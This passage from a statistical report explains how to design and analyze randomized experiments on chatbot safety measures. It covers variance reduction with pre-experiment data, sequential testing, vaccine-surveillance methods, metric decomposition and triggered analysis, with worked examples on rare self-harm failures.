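In tests so far, language models' predictions have added little to existing data. In a test of search rankings on a large online platform, Arbour and colleagues analyzed 5,000 users, 70% of whom made no purchase or other conversion. Adjusting for each user's earlier number of conversions reduced the variance by 15.5%, adjusting for the language model's prediction reduced it by 1.3%, and adjusting for both reduced it by 16.4%. In an email marketing test with about 42,600 customers, the language model's prediction reduced the variance by 1.1%, while a simple regression on eight customer attributes reduced it by 2.9%. Language models may do better with chat logs because the logs consist of text. But the gain is limited when outcomes are binary (yes or no). Arbour and colleagues cite a benchmark of 50 biomedical trials in which the median reduction was 13% for continuous outcomes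 and 5% for binary ones.

### The limit for rare harms

For a rare harm, most of the variance usually comes from chance, which even a perfect predictor cannot account for. The derivation below is original to this report and uses a deliberately simple model.

Suppose each user produces bad turns at a personal rate. Given that rate, the number of bad turns during the experiment follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent rare events, in which the variance equals the mean. Across users the rates have mean *μ* and variance *kμ*². The number *k* is the squared coefficient of variation and measures how unequal the users are. The variance of the counts is the average chance variance plus the variance of the rates:

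variance = *μ* + *kμ*².

Data from before the experiment can at best reveal every user's rate exactly. Adjustment would then remove *kμ*² and leave *μ*, so the share of the variance it removes cannot exceed

ceiling = *kμ*²/(*μ* + *kμ*²) = *kμ*/(1 + *kμ*).

The analyst sees only a past count, which varies by chance around the rate. If the earlier period is as long as the experiment and the rates stay constant, the past count also has variance *μ* + *kμ*². The two counts have only the rate in common, so their covariance is *kμ*² and their correlation equals the ceiling. CUPED removes a share of the variance equal to the squared correlation, which here is the square of the ceiling. If the earlier period is *m* times as long as the experiment, the share removed is the ceiling multiplied by *mkμ*/(1 + *mkμ*).

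The table uses *μ* = 0.001, or one bad turn per thousand users. At GPT-5.4's rate of 3.7 self-harm failures per 100,000 turns, that is about 27 turns per user. The second column illustrates *k* with a case in which a small group of users shares all the risk equally.

| *k* | Share of users with all the risk | Ceiling | Removed with an equally long earlier period | Removed with a period 12 times as long |
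|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2% | 5% | 0.2% | 2% |
| 200 | 0.5% | 17% | 3% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 50% | 25% | 46% |
| 5,000 | 0.02% | 83% | 69% | 82% |

With *k* = 50, a high-risk user averages about 0.05 bad turns during the experiment, and 19 out of 20 have none. Even an analyst who knew exactly which users were high-risk could not predict which of them would have one. With *k* = 1,000, each high-risk user averages one bad turn, and knowing who they are removes half the variance. Adjustment therefore helps much only when a few users cause most of the events.

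A developer can estimate the ceiling from past logs as 1 minus the ratio of the mean of users' counts to their variance. This estimate is too high if bad turns come in bursts, such as ten in one conversation, because a burst raises the variance without making the next burst predictable. A sudden rise in a user's risk, as in a personal crisis, also weakens the link between past and present counts.

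The ceiling also limits how far adjustment can reduce the number of events a test needs. Detecting a 25% reduction takes about 251 events in the control arm when events are independent, and 502 when *k* = 1,000 and *μ* = 0.001. Adjusting for data from an equally long earlier period lowers the 502 to 377. Knowing every user's rate exactly would lower it to 251, but no further, because adjustment removes only the extra events needed when users differ.

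Only graded turns count toward *μ*. If the developer grades one turn per user to avoid correlated data, *μ* for self-harm failures falls to 0.000037, and even *k* = 1,000 gives a ceiling below 4%. Fabricated facts are more common, and with 27 graded turns per user, *μ* is about 0.087 and a *k* of only 5 gives a ceiling of 30%. The best candidates for adjustment are measures of ordinary use, such as the number of messages or visits, because people's habits persist. CUPED can therefore help more with measuring how much a safety intervention burdens harmless users than with measuring how many rare harms it prevents.

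### Users without a history

New users have no earlier data. Privacy rules and limits on how long a company keeps data can also leave gaps for established users, as Lin and Crespo (2024) point out in *Variance reduction combining pre-experiment and in-experiment data*. (Zhexiao Lin, its first author, is not the Winston Lin who answered Freedman.)

The analyst can give users without a history the average value of the covariate and add a second covariate that marks the value as missing. The adjustment then doesn't reduce the variance of these users' outcomes. It reduces the overall variance by 15% if 60% of users have a history, the variance among them falls by 25%, and users with and without a history have similar outcomes. Dropping the other 40% would raise the reduction to 25% but make the estimate less precise, because it would use data from fewer users. The estimate would also describe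 only established users, and a safety measure may affect newcomers differently.

A new warning about self-harm may lead some users to delete their old conversations. If the analyst collects the covariate at the end of the experiment, it will then be missing more often in the arm with the warning, specifically for users the warning affected. The developer should therefore record the covariate when assigning users to arms. Storing one number per user, such as a count of past violations or a predicted risk, avoids keeping the conversations for the analysis. But an individual score for the risk of self-harm is also sensitive, and a privacy policy may rule it out.

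### Why the first prompt is safe and later prompts are not

A covariate can be measured during the experiment, as long as the intervention cannot have changed it. One example is the prompt a user writes just before the first reply that the intervention could affect. Random assignment gives both arms the same distribution of these prompts, apart from chance. If the conversation began before the experiment, everything up to that reply also qualifies. The prompt does not qualify if users can see the intervention before they type, for instance as a notice on the opening screen.

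The first prompt is available even for new users, and it may predict a harmful reply better than last month's data. A classifier can score the prompt for risk and the analyst can adjust for the score, but the gain is again limited. If all failures come from risky prompts and the model fails on a share *f* of those, knowing which prompts are risky removes roughly a share *f* of the variance in whether a reply is bad. Claude Opus 4.5 failed on 1.4% of single messages with a clear risk in Anthropic's tests, so for such messages the adjustment would remove little more than 1% of the variance. Generating replies from two models to the same conversation removes more of the variation between prompts, because it compares the models on each prompt.

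Later prompts are partly a result of the intervention. If a more supportive reply leads a distressed user to stop asking about methods of self-harm, that user's next messages are less risky and so are the replies. An analyst who adjusts for the riskiness of all prompts removes this part of the benefit from the estimate.

Lin and Crespo give the error in the estimate as −*γΔ*, where *Δ* is the difference in the covariate's average between the arms caused by the intervention, and *γ* is the covariate's slope in the regression. In the example where bad turns fall from 40 to 30 per 100,000, suppose risky prompts fall from 1,000 to 900 per 100,000 and each one adds about 0.04 bad turns. The adjustment shifts the estimate by 0.04 × 100 = 4, so the analyst would report a fall of about 6 instead of 10.

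Lin and Crespo also allow some data from during an experiment, because variables that hardly respond to a given change can predict the outcome better than older data. In 29 experiments at Etsy, they tested whether candidate variables differed between the arms and kept 23 that did not clearly differ. A model with 117 earlier variables had already removed part of the outcome's variance, and adding these 23 removed at least about the same proportion of what remained. They warn that a variable can pass this test and still be affected, so analysts should also exclude variables that the intervention could plausibly change.

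That warning is especially important for small safety effects. With 100,000 independent turns per arm, a test at the 5% level would miss the drop from 1,000 to 900 risky prompts more than a third of the time. The analyst would then keep a covariate that makes the intervention's effect look 40% smaller.

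## Testing while the data arrive

Every calculation so far has assumed that the developer analyzes the data once, at a sample size chosen in advance. But dashboards update from the first hour, and a developer who has just changed a live product has good reason to look. If the change is harmful, waiting four weeks for the planned analysis lets the harm continue. However, checking an ordinary significance test repeatedly and stopping at the first significant result raises its false positive rate above the chosen level.

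### How repeated checks inflate false alarms

If we test at the 5% level each time we look at the data, every extra look increases the chance of a false alarm. The textbook chapter *Sequential Analysis* gives the standard figures, which Peter Armitage and colleagues published in 1969. With equally spaced looks, the probability of at least one false alarm is 14.2% after 5 looks, 37.4% after 100 and 53.0% after 1,000. The James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* gives a probability of nearly 20% for ten looks.

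Five independent tests at the 5% level would give a 22.6% chance of at least one false positive. The chance is lower for five looks at accumulating data because each look includes the data from the earlier ones, so a result that isn't significant at one look usually isn't significant at the next. The chance still rises with each look, but more slowly. Johari, Pekelis and Walsh (2015) point out in *Always Valid Inference* that someone willing to wait indefinitely is certain to see a significant result eventually, even if the intervention has no effect.

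### Wald's test and the next bad turn

In 1945 the statistician Abraham Wald published the sequential probability ratio test, which an analyst may check after every observation. It compares two specific hypotheses using the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the data so far under one hypothesis divided by their probability under the other. The test ends as soon as this ratio rises above an upper threshold or falls below a lower one.

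The test suits rare harms well, because the analyst needs to track only the bad events. Let RR be the rate of bad turns in the treated arm divided by the rate in the control arm. If the arms are equally large and the control rate is *p*, the treated rate is RR × *p*, and the next bad turn falls in the treated arm with probability

RR/(1 + RR).

The rate *p* cancels. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (Lindon and Malek, 2020) uses this to build sequential tests that remain valid when the underlying rate drifts by the same proportion in both arms. For example, the tests remain valid if a news story doubles the number of conversations about suicide in both arms for a day.

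The following calculation is original to this report. A developer wants to test whether an intervention halves the rate of bad turns or leaves it unchanged, with a one-sided 5% error rate and 80% power. The next bad turn falls in the treated arm with probability 1/3 if the intervention halves the rate and 1/2 if it does nothing. Each bad turn in the control arm therefore multiplies the likelihood ratio by (2/3)/(1/2) = 4/3, and each one in the treated arm multiplies it by (1/3)/(1/2) = 2/3. The developer concludes that the rate has halved if the ratio reaches 16, and that nothing has changed if it falls to 0.21. Starting from a ratio of 1, ten bad turns in a row in the control arm or four in a row in the treated arm would end the test.

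The thresholds come from the error rates. Any sequence of events that takes the ratio to 16 is at least 16 times as probable under a halved rate as under no change. If 80% of experiments with a halved rate end at this threshold, at most 80%/16 = 5% of experiments with no change can end there. The same argument gives a lower threshold of 0.20/0.95.

If the rate has halved, the logarithm of the ratio rises by 0.0566 per event on average. It averages 1.91 when the test ends, so the test takes about 1.91/0.0566 = 34 events on average. The table compares this with a test done after a fixed number of events.

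| True effect | Wald's test, average number of events | Fixed test |
|---|---|---|
| Rate halved | 34 | 54 |
| Rate down 36% (the slowest case) | 38 | 54 |
| No change | 23 | 54 |

These are totals over both arms. If the intervention halved the rate, the 54 events would split into about 36 in the control arm and 18 in the treatment arm. The earlier figure of 63 events in the control arm alone was for a two-sided test and used the control arm's variance for both arms. At GPT-5.4's rate of self-harm failures, collecting 34 events would take about 610,000 graded turns per arm, and collecting 54 would take about 970,000.

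Wald's averages are slightly too low because the ratio usually overshoots a threshold. Some individual runs last longer than 54 events. The calculation also treats events as independent, so the developer should count only each user's first bad turn.

*Empirical Bayes Multistage Testing for Large-Scale Experiments* (2022) notes that, for two fully specified hypotheses, no sequential test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average than the test above. Its weakness is that the analyst must specify the effect. If the intervention really prevents 10% of bad turns, the test will return "no change" about nine times in ten.

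### A few planned looks

Medical researchers instead used group sequential designs, which fix the number of looks at the data in advance and set the threshold at each look strictly enough to keep the total false alarm rate at 5%. Mathis and Waudby-Smith (2026), in *Confidence Horizons*, describe the two classic versions. Pocock's design uses the same threshold at every look. For ten looks, McPherson found that testing at the 1.07% level each time keeps the total at 5%. O'Brien and Fleming's design starts with a very strict threshold and ends with one close to that of a single test. With five looks, it requires an estimate at least 4.56, 3.23, 2.63, 2.28 and finally 2.04 standard errors from zero, while Pocock's requires 2.41 each time.

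The choice of design matters to a developer who expects a small effect, because it changes the maximum sample needed to keep 80% power. With five looks at the data, Pocock's design needs a maximum sample about 23% larger than a single analysis would, while O'Brien and Fleming's needs one only about 3% larger. But O'Brien and Fleming's design can stop early only for a very large effect.

Mathis and Waudby-Smith extend both designs to continuous checking between a first look and a fixed end date. Their intervals are narrower than those that must stay valid however long the test runs. In their simulations, designs with a few looks had slightly more power, while tests with continuous checking stopped noticeably sooner.

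### Tests for an effect of unknown size

Commercial testing platforms cannot count on their customers to plan when they will check the data or to know the size of the effect in advance. For one such platform, Johari and colleagues adapted the mixture test, which Herbert Robbins had introduced in 1970. This test averages the likelihood ratio over a distribution of possible effects, whereas Wald's test uses a single alternative. The mixture test rejects "no effect" if the average ever reaches 1/*α*, which is 20 for an error rate *α* of 5%.

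The guarantee holds for any number of looks. Every sequence of data that takes the average to 20 is at least 20 times as probable under the mixture of effects as under no effect. The probabilities of all such sequences under the mixture add up to at most 1, so under no effect they add up to at most 1/20. Dividing 1 by the highest average reached so far gives an always-valid p-value. A customer can watch this p-value continuously and stop whenever they like, and the p-value will fall below 0.05 in at most 5% of experiments where nothing has changed.

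The analyst has to choose the distribution of effects, but a poor choice does little harm. In simulations by Johari and colleagues, using a normal distribution whose variance was wrong by a factor of 10 lengthened the average test by less than 5%, while an error of a factor of 1,000 doubled its length.

Johari and colleagues also compared the mixture test with fixed tests on data from more than 40,000 customer experiments. When the fixed test's sample size was based on the effect actually observed in the experiment, which nobody knows that precisely beforehand, the mixture test was sometimes shorter but could take two to three times as many observations. When the effect assumed for planning was off by 30% or 50%, the mixture test was typically much shorter.

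Not knowing the effect in advance means waiting for more bad turns, which takes a long time when they are rare. In Lindon and Malek's test with equal weight on every possible treated share, a two-to-one split between the arms reaches the threshold of 20 only after about 90 bad turns. In an exact two-sided test that the developer runs only once, the same split would be significant after about 42.

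### Confidence sequences and their price

A test shows only whether there is an effect, and a developer also wants to know how large it is. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018) construct the matching intervals in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*. A 95% confidence sequence gives an interval after each observation, and in 95% of experiments *every* interval contains the true value. With ordinary 95% intervals, this guarantee holds only for one sample size at a time.

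The most convenient version uses a normal distribution as the mixture. If *s* is the standard error after *n* observations, the interval is

estimate ± *s* × √[(1 + *λ*/*n*) × ln((*n* + *λ*)/(*λα*²))].

The square root replaces the 1.96 of an ordinary interval. The analyst chooses *λ* before the experiment to set the sample size at which the interval is tightest relative to an ordinary one. For *α* = 0.05, the best *λ* is the target sample size divided by about 8.2. At the target, the square root is then 3.04, so the interval is about 1.5 times as wide as an ordinary one. Because width shrinks with the square root of the sample size, matching the ordinary interval's width at the target takes about 2.4 times as many observations.

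| Sample size relative to the target | Half-width in standard errors | Sample needed to match a fixed interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 8.9 | 21 times |
| 1/10 | 3.8 | 3.8 times |
| 1 | 3.0 | 2.4 times |
| 10 | 3.2 | 2.7 times |
| 100 | 3.6 | 3.3 times |

Aiming too high does more harm than aiming too low, so Howard and colleagues advise a conservatively low target. In the example with 40 and 30 bad turns per 100,000, the ordinary interval ran from a fall of 26 to a rise of 6. A confidence sequence with the best tuning would run from a fall of 35 to a rise of 15.

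Power falls less than precision does. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect by the target sample size, the sample needs to be at most (3.04 + 0.84)²/(1.96 + 0.84)², or 1.9, times as large, and many of these tests would end before reaching that size.

### Faulty releases at Netflix

*Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) describes how Netflix uses sequential tests to catch software faults before they reach all users. Netflix randomly assigns a small group of users to the new version of its application and another group to a copy of the old one, a practice known as canary testing. Its earlier system used tests meant for a single analysis, but developers ran them repeatedly to catch faults early, which caused false alarms and led them to look for faults that did not exist.

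The new tests compare whole distributions. A release can leave the average delay before a video starts unchanged and still make the longest delays longer, which Netflix's engineers regard as a severe fault. The tests use confidence sequences that cover every quantile (the median, the 75th percentile and so on) at once. A test ends when the data show clearly that the two distributions differ, or that any difference is smaller than a tolerance the developer has set. Without the second rule, a test of a sound release might never end.

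In one case, a new version slowed the start of playback, and the sequential p-value fell below 0.01 after about 65 seconds. The 99% interval for the rise in the median delay ran from 11 to 255 milliseconds. In another, a bug stopped some devices from playing anything. The test compared the times between successful starts in the two groups and flagged the fault after about 11 seconds. The earlier method would have taken at least 30 minutes to detect the problem in each case.

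Such speed requires many events, and Lindon and colleagues note that tests take longer when events arrive slowly, as on a rarely used device. Their test for event counts also assumes that the pattern of waiting times between events stays constant, which is reasonable over a minute but doubtful over a week. For slow metrics they suggest Lindon and Malek's test, which uses each arm's share of events and still works when event rates change. Rare chatbot harms are slow metrics.

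### Vaccine side effects

Vaccine safety monitoring is closer to the problem of rare harms in chatbots, because serious side effects are rare and a new vaccine quickly reaches many people. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and several health maintenance organizations set up the Vaccine Safety Datalink in 1990. In 2005, according to the review *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance*, the Datalink added rapid cycle analysis, which tests accumulating health records at short intervals. *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea* followed the same approach with monthly tests. The study compared how often each outcome occurred in a risk period after vaccination with an estimate of how often it normally occurs, and tested the difference sequentially.

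These programs commonly use the maximized sequential probability ratio test of the biostatistician Martin Kulldorff and colleagues. Wald's test requires a specific increase in risk, and nobody knows beforehand whether a vaccine might double a risk or raise it tenfold. Kulldorff's test inserts whichever increase fits the data best. If the background rate predicts *μ* cases and *c* occur, with *c* above *μ*, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is

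*c* × ln(*c*/*μ*) − (*c* − *μ*).

With 10 expected cases and 20 observed, the log-likelihood ratio is 3.86, a likelihood ratio of about 48. Choosing the best-fitting increase after seeing the data inflates the ratio, so a threshold of 20 no longer limits false alarms to 5%. The analyst therefore computes a higher threshold for the planned length of surveillance. Some programs use an alpha-spending plan, which divides the 5% among the tests in proportion to the information that has arrived. *Post-approval safety studies of vaccines in pregnancy* describes this method and recommends following up any signal with a large cohort study, because the rapid tests can do little to adjust for other differences between the groups.

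Sequential methods control errors due to chance, but they will flag a spurious trend as quickly as a real harm. According to *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems*, developers ran an early trial of the Datalink's system on older vaccines whose risks they already knew. An older whooping cough vaccine appeared to cause fewer seizures than its gentler successor, the opposite of what earlier studies had suggested. Recorded seizure rates had been rising over time, probably because data collection had improved. A developer who compares a new model with last month's rate faces the same risk, which can be avoided by running randomized arms at the same time.

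*Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* points to another hidden assumption, that data from earlier tests do not change later. But hospitals correct health records, and a developer who improves the grader halfway through a chatbot experiment may relabel the earlier turns. The earlier tests then used up part of the 5% on data that have since changed.

### Stopping harm and confirming a benefit

Sequential tests are most useful when a release does serious harm, because they stop sooner when the harm is greater. Suppose a developer uses Wald's test, with the same error rates as before, to watch for a doubling of self-harm failures from 3.7 per 100,000 turns. If the rate doubles, the test again takes about 34 events on average, or about 310,000 graded turns per arm. If the rate rises tenfold, the same test stops after about 13 events, or 32,000 turns per arm. A fixed test for a doubling would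 need about 490,000 turns per arm in either case.

Most of this advantage disappears when the goal is to confirm a slight benefit. Detecting a 10% fall in fabricated facts takes about 490,000 graded turns per arm in a single analysis. With a confidence sequence tuned to the end of the experiment, an interval of the same width takes about 1.2 million. Little can offset the need for this extra data, since a slight effect becomes visible only when most of the data are in, and confirming a small improvement a few weeks late does limited damage. Stopping early also narrows the population sampled. As Howard and colleagues observe, many online experiments run for at least a week to cover weekly patterns of use, and a result from Tuesday afternoon may not hold on Sunday.

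The developer can use both approaches in one experiment. They can test for harm sequentially from the first hour, and analyze the benefit once at the planned end or at a few looks with O'Brien and Fleming's thresholds. Each test has its own error rate, so testing for many kinds of harm at once requires a further correction.

### Estimates after an early stop

An experiment that stops at the first significant result tends to exaggerate the effect. Early on, the standard error is large, so only a large estimate can cross the threshold. The experiments that stop then are disproportionately ones where chance inflated the estimate.

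In a Pocock design with 80% power, one look halfway and one at the end, the threshold at both looks is 2.18 standard errors, and about 46% of experiments stop halfway. In those experiments, the estimate is on average 41% too high. If the intervention truly prevents 25% of bad turns, their average estimate is a reduction of about 35%. The estimates from experiments that continue to the end are on average 18% too low, because the experiments with high estimates at the halfway look have already stopped. Over all experiments, the estimate is on average about 10% too high.

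A confidence sequence does not remove this bias, but its intervals remain valid at any stopping time, so the developer should report the interval along with the estimate. Collecting more data after the threshold is crossed reduces the bias, and a confidence sequence allows this without penalty. If the early result shows a benefit, continuing withholds the measure from the control arm for longer. If it shows harm, the developer will usually have to stop and accept an imprecise estimate.

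### Adding data from before the experiment

Sequential tests work with the adjustment methods of the previous section, including CUPED. Lindon, Ham and colleagues (2022) show in *Anytime-Valid Inference in Linear Models and Regression-Adjusted Causal Inference* that the analyst can run the usual regression on earlier data and use its standard error as *s* in the formula for the confidence sequence. The result is approximate but becomes more accurate as the sample grows.

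To check the error rate, they simulated 1,000 experiments in which the treatment had no effect and tested after every observation, up to 10,000. The ordinary regression test gave a false positive in 722 experiments and the sequential version in 38.

They then used data from a Netflix release that had shortened the delay before playback. A device's connection and hardware rarely change, so delays before and after the release had a correlation of about 0.7. In simulations based on these data, adjustment reduced the average number of observations before the sequential test stopped from 9,350 to 4,120. This 56% reduction is slightly larger than the 49% that the CUPED formula gives for a correlation of 0.7. In this case, adjustment offset much of the increase in sample size that continuous checking requires.

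*Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) extends the approach to more flexible predictions with doubly robust estimators, which combine a model of the outcome with a model of who receives the treatment. Howard and colleagues offer a stricter method for outcomes with known limits, such as yes or no. Their method allows any prediction of a user's outcome made before that outcome arrives. Better predictions narrow the interval, but the coverage guarantee holds at every sample size even when the predictions are poor.

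For rare harms with few graded turns per user, adjustment still removes too little variance to offset much of the 2.4-fold penalty of a confidence sequence. The approximate methods also need enough events by the first look for the normal curve to fit. A developer who expects only a few bad turns in the first days should start with a test on event counts, and use the adjusted confidence sequence for frequent outcomes such as wrongful refusals or messages per user.

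## Splitting a safety metric into parts

A developer can split a safety metric into parts, in addition to using adjustment and sequential testing, which leave the metric unchanged. Splitting helps because an intervention usually acts on only one part, and the other parts add noise or grading work.

### Three factors

The rate of harm per turn is roughly a product:

rate of harm = *q* × *b* × *h*.

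Here *q* is the share of turns in a risky context, such as a conversation with a suicidal user, *b* is the rate of bad replies in those contexts, and *h* is the share of those bad replies that lead to real harm. If *q* is 0.05%, *b* is 10% and *h* is 2%, one turn in a million leads to harm. The product leaves out bad replies in harmless contexts and harm that follows a reply the graders consider good.

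| Factor | Interventions that can lower it |
|---|---|
| Share of risky contexts, *q* | Age limits, account bans, a notice on the opening screen |
| Rate of bad replies in them, *b* | New training, a filter, routing to a safer model |
| Rate of harm after a bad reply, *h* | Warnings, a banner with a crisis hotline |

Deng, Hagar and colleagues (2024) point out in *Metric Decomposition in A/B Tests* that when the factors of a product change by small percentages, the product changes by approximately the sum of those percentages. If better training lowers *b* by 10% while a news story raises *q* by 10%, the overall rate of bad replies falls by only 1%. If *q* falls by 10% and *b* stays the same, the overall rate falls by 10%, just as it would if an intervention had lowered *b* by 10%.

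*A Unified Approach to Interpretable Causal Root Cause Attribution* (Zhou, Janzing and colleagues, 2026) describes a formula that analysts at Amazon use to separate these movements. For each group of cases, the share effect is the change in the group's share times the gap between its old rate and the old overall rate. The rate effect is the change in the group's rate times its new share. If *q* rises from 0.05% to 0.06% while *b* falls from 10% to 9%, bad replies rise from 5 to 5.4 per 100,000 turns. The formula splits this change into +1.0 from the larger risky share and −0.6 from the lower rate of bad replies within it.

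The formula assumes that the parts do not influence each other, and it failed in simulations by Zhou and colleagues in which they did. A blunt refusal may lead users to rephrase a dangerous request several times, which raises *q*. The formula would attribute that rise to the users, although the model's replies caused it. In a randomized experiment, a difference in *q* between the arms after the opening prompts suggests that the intervention changed what users wrote.

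The share *q* can also fall because users write more harmless messages. If ordinary use grows by 10% and the number of bad replies stays the same, the overall rate of bad replies falls by 9%. Jeunen and Ustimenko (2024), in *Learning Metrics that Maximise Power for Accelerated A/B-Tests*, found a similar problem with ratios at the social media company ShareChat, where likes per video can fall even when people like more videos, if the number they watch grows by a larger percentage. Developers should therefore report the counts along with the rate.

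The last factor, *h*, is the hardest to observe, and a rise in it can cancel an improvement in *b*. Suppose half of all bad replies are mild and never lead to harm, while 4% of the severe ones lead to harm. A filter that blocks all the mild replies and none of the severe ones halves *b* but doubles *h* from 2% to 4%, so it prevents no harm.

### Triggered analysis and dilution

If an intervention acts only in certain cases, the developer can analyze only those cases. Microsoft's search engine Bing has features that affect less than 0.1% of traffic, such as a better answer to questions about the weather. *Diluted Treatment Effect Estimation for Trigger Analysis in Online Controlled Experiments* (Deng and Hu, 2015) explains how to analyze such features. A case triggers if the feature acts on it, or would have acted on it in the other arm. The system therefore also has to record when the feature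 would have appeared for control users. For a filter, this means running it in both arms and letting it block replies in only one.

Deng and Hu distinguish session-trigger analysis, which keeps only sessions (visits) in which the feature triggered, from user-trigger analysis, which keeps everything a user does from the first triggered session on. User-trigger analysis allows for lasting effects. For example, a user who receives a cold refusal in a crisis may use the chatbot less for weeks, which only user-trigger analysis would count.

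The result describes the triggered cases. To get the effect on everyone, the developer dilutes it:

overall effect = triggered effect × share of users who triggered.

This works for totals such as messages per user. It can fail for an average of each user's rate, because users with a large effect may also trigger more often. Deng and Hu give an example with two users. The first has two sessions, and the feature triggers in one of them, saving 100 milliseconds. The second has ten sessions, and the feature triggers in one of them, saving 20 milliseconds. The users' average savings per session are 50 and 2 milliseconds, so the overall effect is 26 milliseconds. Multiplying the average triggered saving of 60 milliseconds by the average trigger rate of 30% gives 18 milliseconds. The correct method multiplies each user's triggered effect by that user's trigger rate before averaging.

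Deng and Hu prefer to avoid the dilution step. They use the untriggered data as a covariate in CUPED, which works because the intervention cannot have changed those data, and this estimates the overall effect directly. They tested the method on three Bing experiments with 28 to 40 million users each. The variance of the estimate fell to 1.75% of its original value when 1.3% of sessions triggered, but only to 46% when 60% of sessions did.

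### Two cases with a risky share of 0.05%

How much triggering helps depends on whether the metric also varies outside the triggered cases. The calculations here are original to this report and assume that the trigger misses nothing, the intervention does not affect the trigger, and cases are independent.

Suppose 0.05% of users enter a risky context, monthly retention is 50%, and a safety measure lowers retention by 2 percentage points among the users in risky contexts. By the sample size rule, detecting the drop takes 15.7 × 0.25/0.02², or about 9,800 risky users per arm, which requires about 20 million total users per arm. If the analysis includes all users instead of only those who trigger by entering a risky context, the drop is diluted to 0.001 percentage points. Detecting it would then take about 39 billion users per arm, which is more than the world's population. Triggering therefore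 reduces the traffic needed by a factor of 2,000, which is one divided by the share of users in risky contexts. This agrees with a rule of thumb in Airbnb's *Zero to Hero* (Deng, Kanai and colleagues, 2021) that triggering divides the variance by about the inverse of the trigger rate.

Suppose bad replies occur only in risky contexts, which make up 0.05% of turns, and an intervention lowers the rate of bad replies in those contexts from 10% to 9%. Detecting this drop takes 15.7 × 0.09/0.01², or about 14,000 risky turns per arm. In a uniform sample of all turns, the rate falls from 5 to 4.5 per 100,000, and detecting the drop takes about 31 million turns per arm.

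| | Retention falls by 2 points | Bad replies fall from 10% to 9% |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic per arm without the trigger | 39 billion users | 31 million turns |
| Traffic per arm with the trigger | 20 million users | 28 million turns |
| Cases to analyze per arm with the trigger | 9,800 users | 14,000 turns |

When measuring bad replies, the trigger reduces the traffic needed by only a tenth, because the harmless turns it removes all score zero and add almost no variance. But it cuts the grading work by a factor of about 2,200.

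Chen, Liu and Xu (2018) drew the same distinction at LinkedIn in *Automatic Detection and Diagnosis of Biased Online Experiments*. In an experiment on profile pages, profile views are a "fully-covered" metric, because only users who trigger can have them. Total page views are "partially-covered", because users also visit other pages. In a safety experiment, bad replies in risky contexts are fully covered and retention is partially covered. Triggering should therefore make measurements of side effects much more sensitive, and measurements of prevented harm much cheaper.

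### When the trigger is imperfect

False alarms increase the number of turns that need grading but cause no other problems. If a classifier flags 1% of turns, including every risky one, bad replies make up 0.5% of the flagged turns. Detecting the same 10% relative reduction then takes about 312,000 graded turns per arm instead of 14,000.

Missed cases can distort the result. Suppose a filter uses the same classifier as the analysis, the classifier misses 40% of risky contexts, and the filter halves bad replies in the other 60%. The triggered analysis shows a 50% reduction, but total bad replies fall by only 30%. To detect this gap, the developer also has to grade some unflagged turns, and weighted sampling can keep the amount of grading reasonable.

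A trigger that the intervention can influence is even riskier. Chen and colleagues report that about 10% of LinkedIn's triggered experiments used to be biased. One tested job recommendations on people who were not actively looking for work. The better algorithm led some of them to click on more jobs. A separate model reclassified them as active job seekers, so they dropped out of the experiment. In another experiment, LinkedIn stopped showing a promotion to users who had clicked it or seen it more than twice, and its code also stopped counting them. Only the arm with the promotion lost users this way, and they tended to be the most active. A crisis banner with a limit on how often it appears could cause the same error.

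LinkedIn checks for such bias by testing whether the numbers of triggered users match the planned split. This test is too weak when the safety effect being measured is small. Suppose each arm should have 14,000 risky turns, and the intervention causes the trigger to miss 140 of them, all with bad replies. The measured rate of bad replies then falls from 10% to 9.1%, a drop almost as large as the effect the experiment was meant to detect. The difference of 140 turns is less than one standard error, so the test would detect it only about 13% of the time. As with covariates, using only each user's first risky prompt avoids the problem.

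Some triggers are visible in only one arm. For example, if users have to switch on a safety feature, nobody knows which control users would have done so. Deng, Kanai and colleagues use the fact that such a feature cannot affect people who decline it. They reweight the control arm to resemble the people in the treated arm who declined the feature, so any remaining difference between those groups should be chance. They then subtract a multiple of that difference from the effect estimate, as in CUPED. In one Airbnb experiment, this reduced the variance by a factor of 60. Because the method depends on the reweighting, the estimate is biased if people who switch on the feature differ from those who decline it in ways the data do not record.

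A new model may have no natural trigger. In *Improving precision of A/B experiments using trigger intensity*, Das, Lee and Sinha (2024) at Amazon count a case as triggered when the old and new models give different outputs. Running both models on every case is expensive, so they check a random sample for each product and estimate how often it triggers. This lowered the standard error by 36%, equivalent to having about 2.5 times the traffic. Their example is a model that ranks product images, which often produces the same order as its predecessor. Two chatbots rarely write identical replies, so almost every turn would trigger. A chatbot developer has to define risky contexts by the prompt instead, and separately check whether the new model behaves worse elsewhere.

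### Combinations learned from past experiments

A developer who cannot define a trigger can look for a part of the metric that past changes have hardly moved. At Airbnb, nights booked per guest is the product of bookings per guest and nights per booking. Deng, Hagar and colleagues reanalyzed 116 past experiments and found that bookings per guest changed significantly in 30 of them, but nights booked per guest in only 11. Nights per booking changed significantly in 5, about as many as chance alone would produce. Most of the signal was therefore in bookings per guest, and nights per booking mainly added noise.

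The estimated effect is therefore the change in the responsive part plus *θ* times the change in the quiet part, where *θ* is chosen from past experiments, for example to minimize the average squared error. Setting *θ* to 1 gives the change in the original metric, and setting it to 0 drops the quiet part. Unlike CUPED, this method can bias the estimate, because an unusual intervention may affect the part that is normally quiet.

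Jeunen and Ustimenko go further and learn a weighted sum of ten metrics, such as the number of sessions and positive or negative feedback. They had 153 past experiments from ShareChat and its sister platform Moj, 58 of them with a clear result on the company's main long-term metric. An earlier method chose the weights that maximized the average *z*-score, the estimated effect divided by its standard error. This gives too much weight to a few very large scores. A metric that scores −2.58 in one experiment and 8.00 in another has a higher average than one that scores 1.97 in both, even though its first result is significant in the wrong direction. Jeunen and Ustimenko instead chose weights that minimized the p-values for effects in the correct direction. Their learned metrics produced no significant results in the wrong direction in the experiments with known outcomes.

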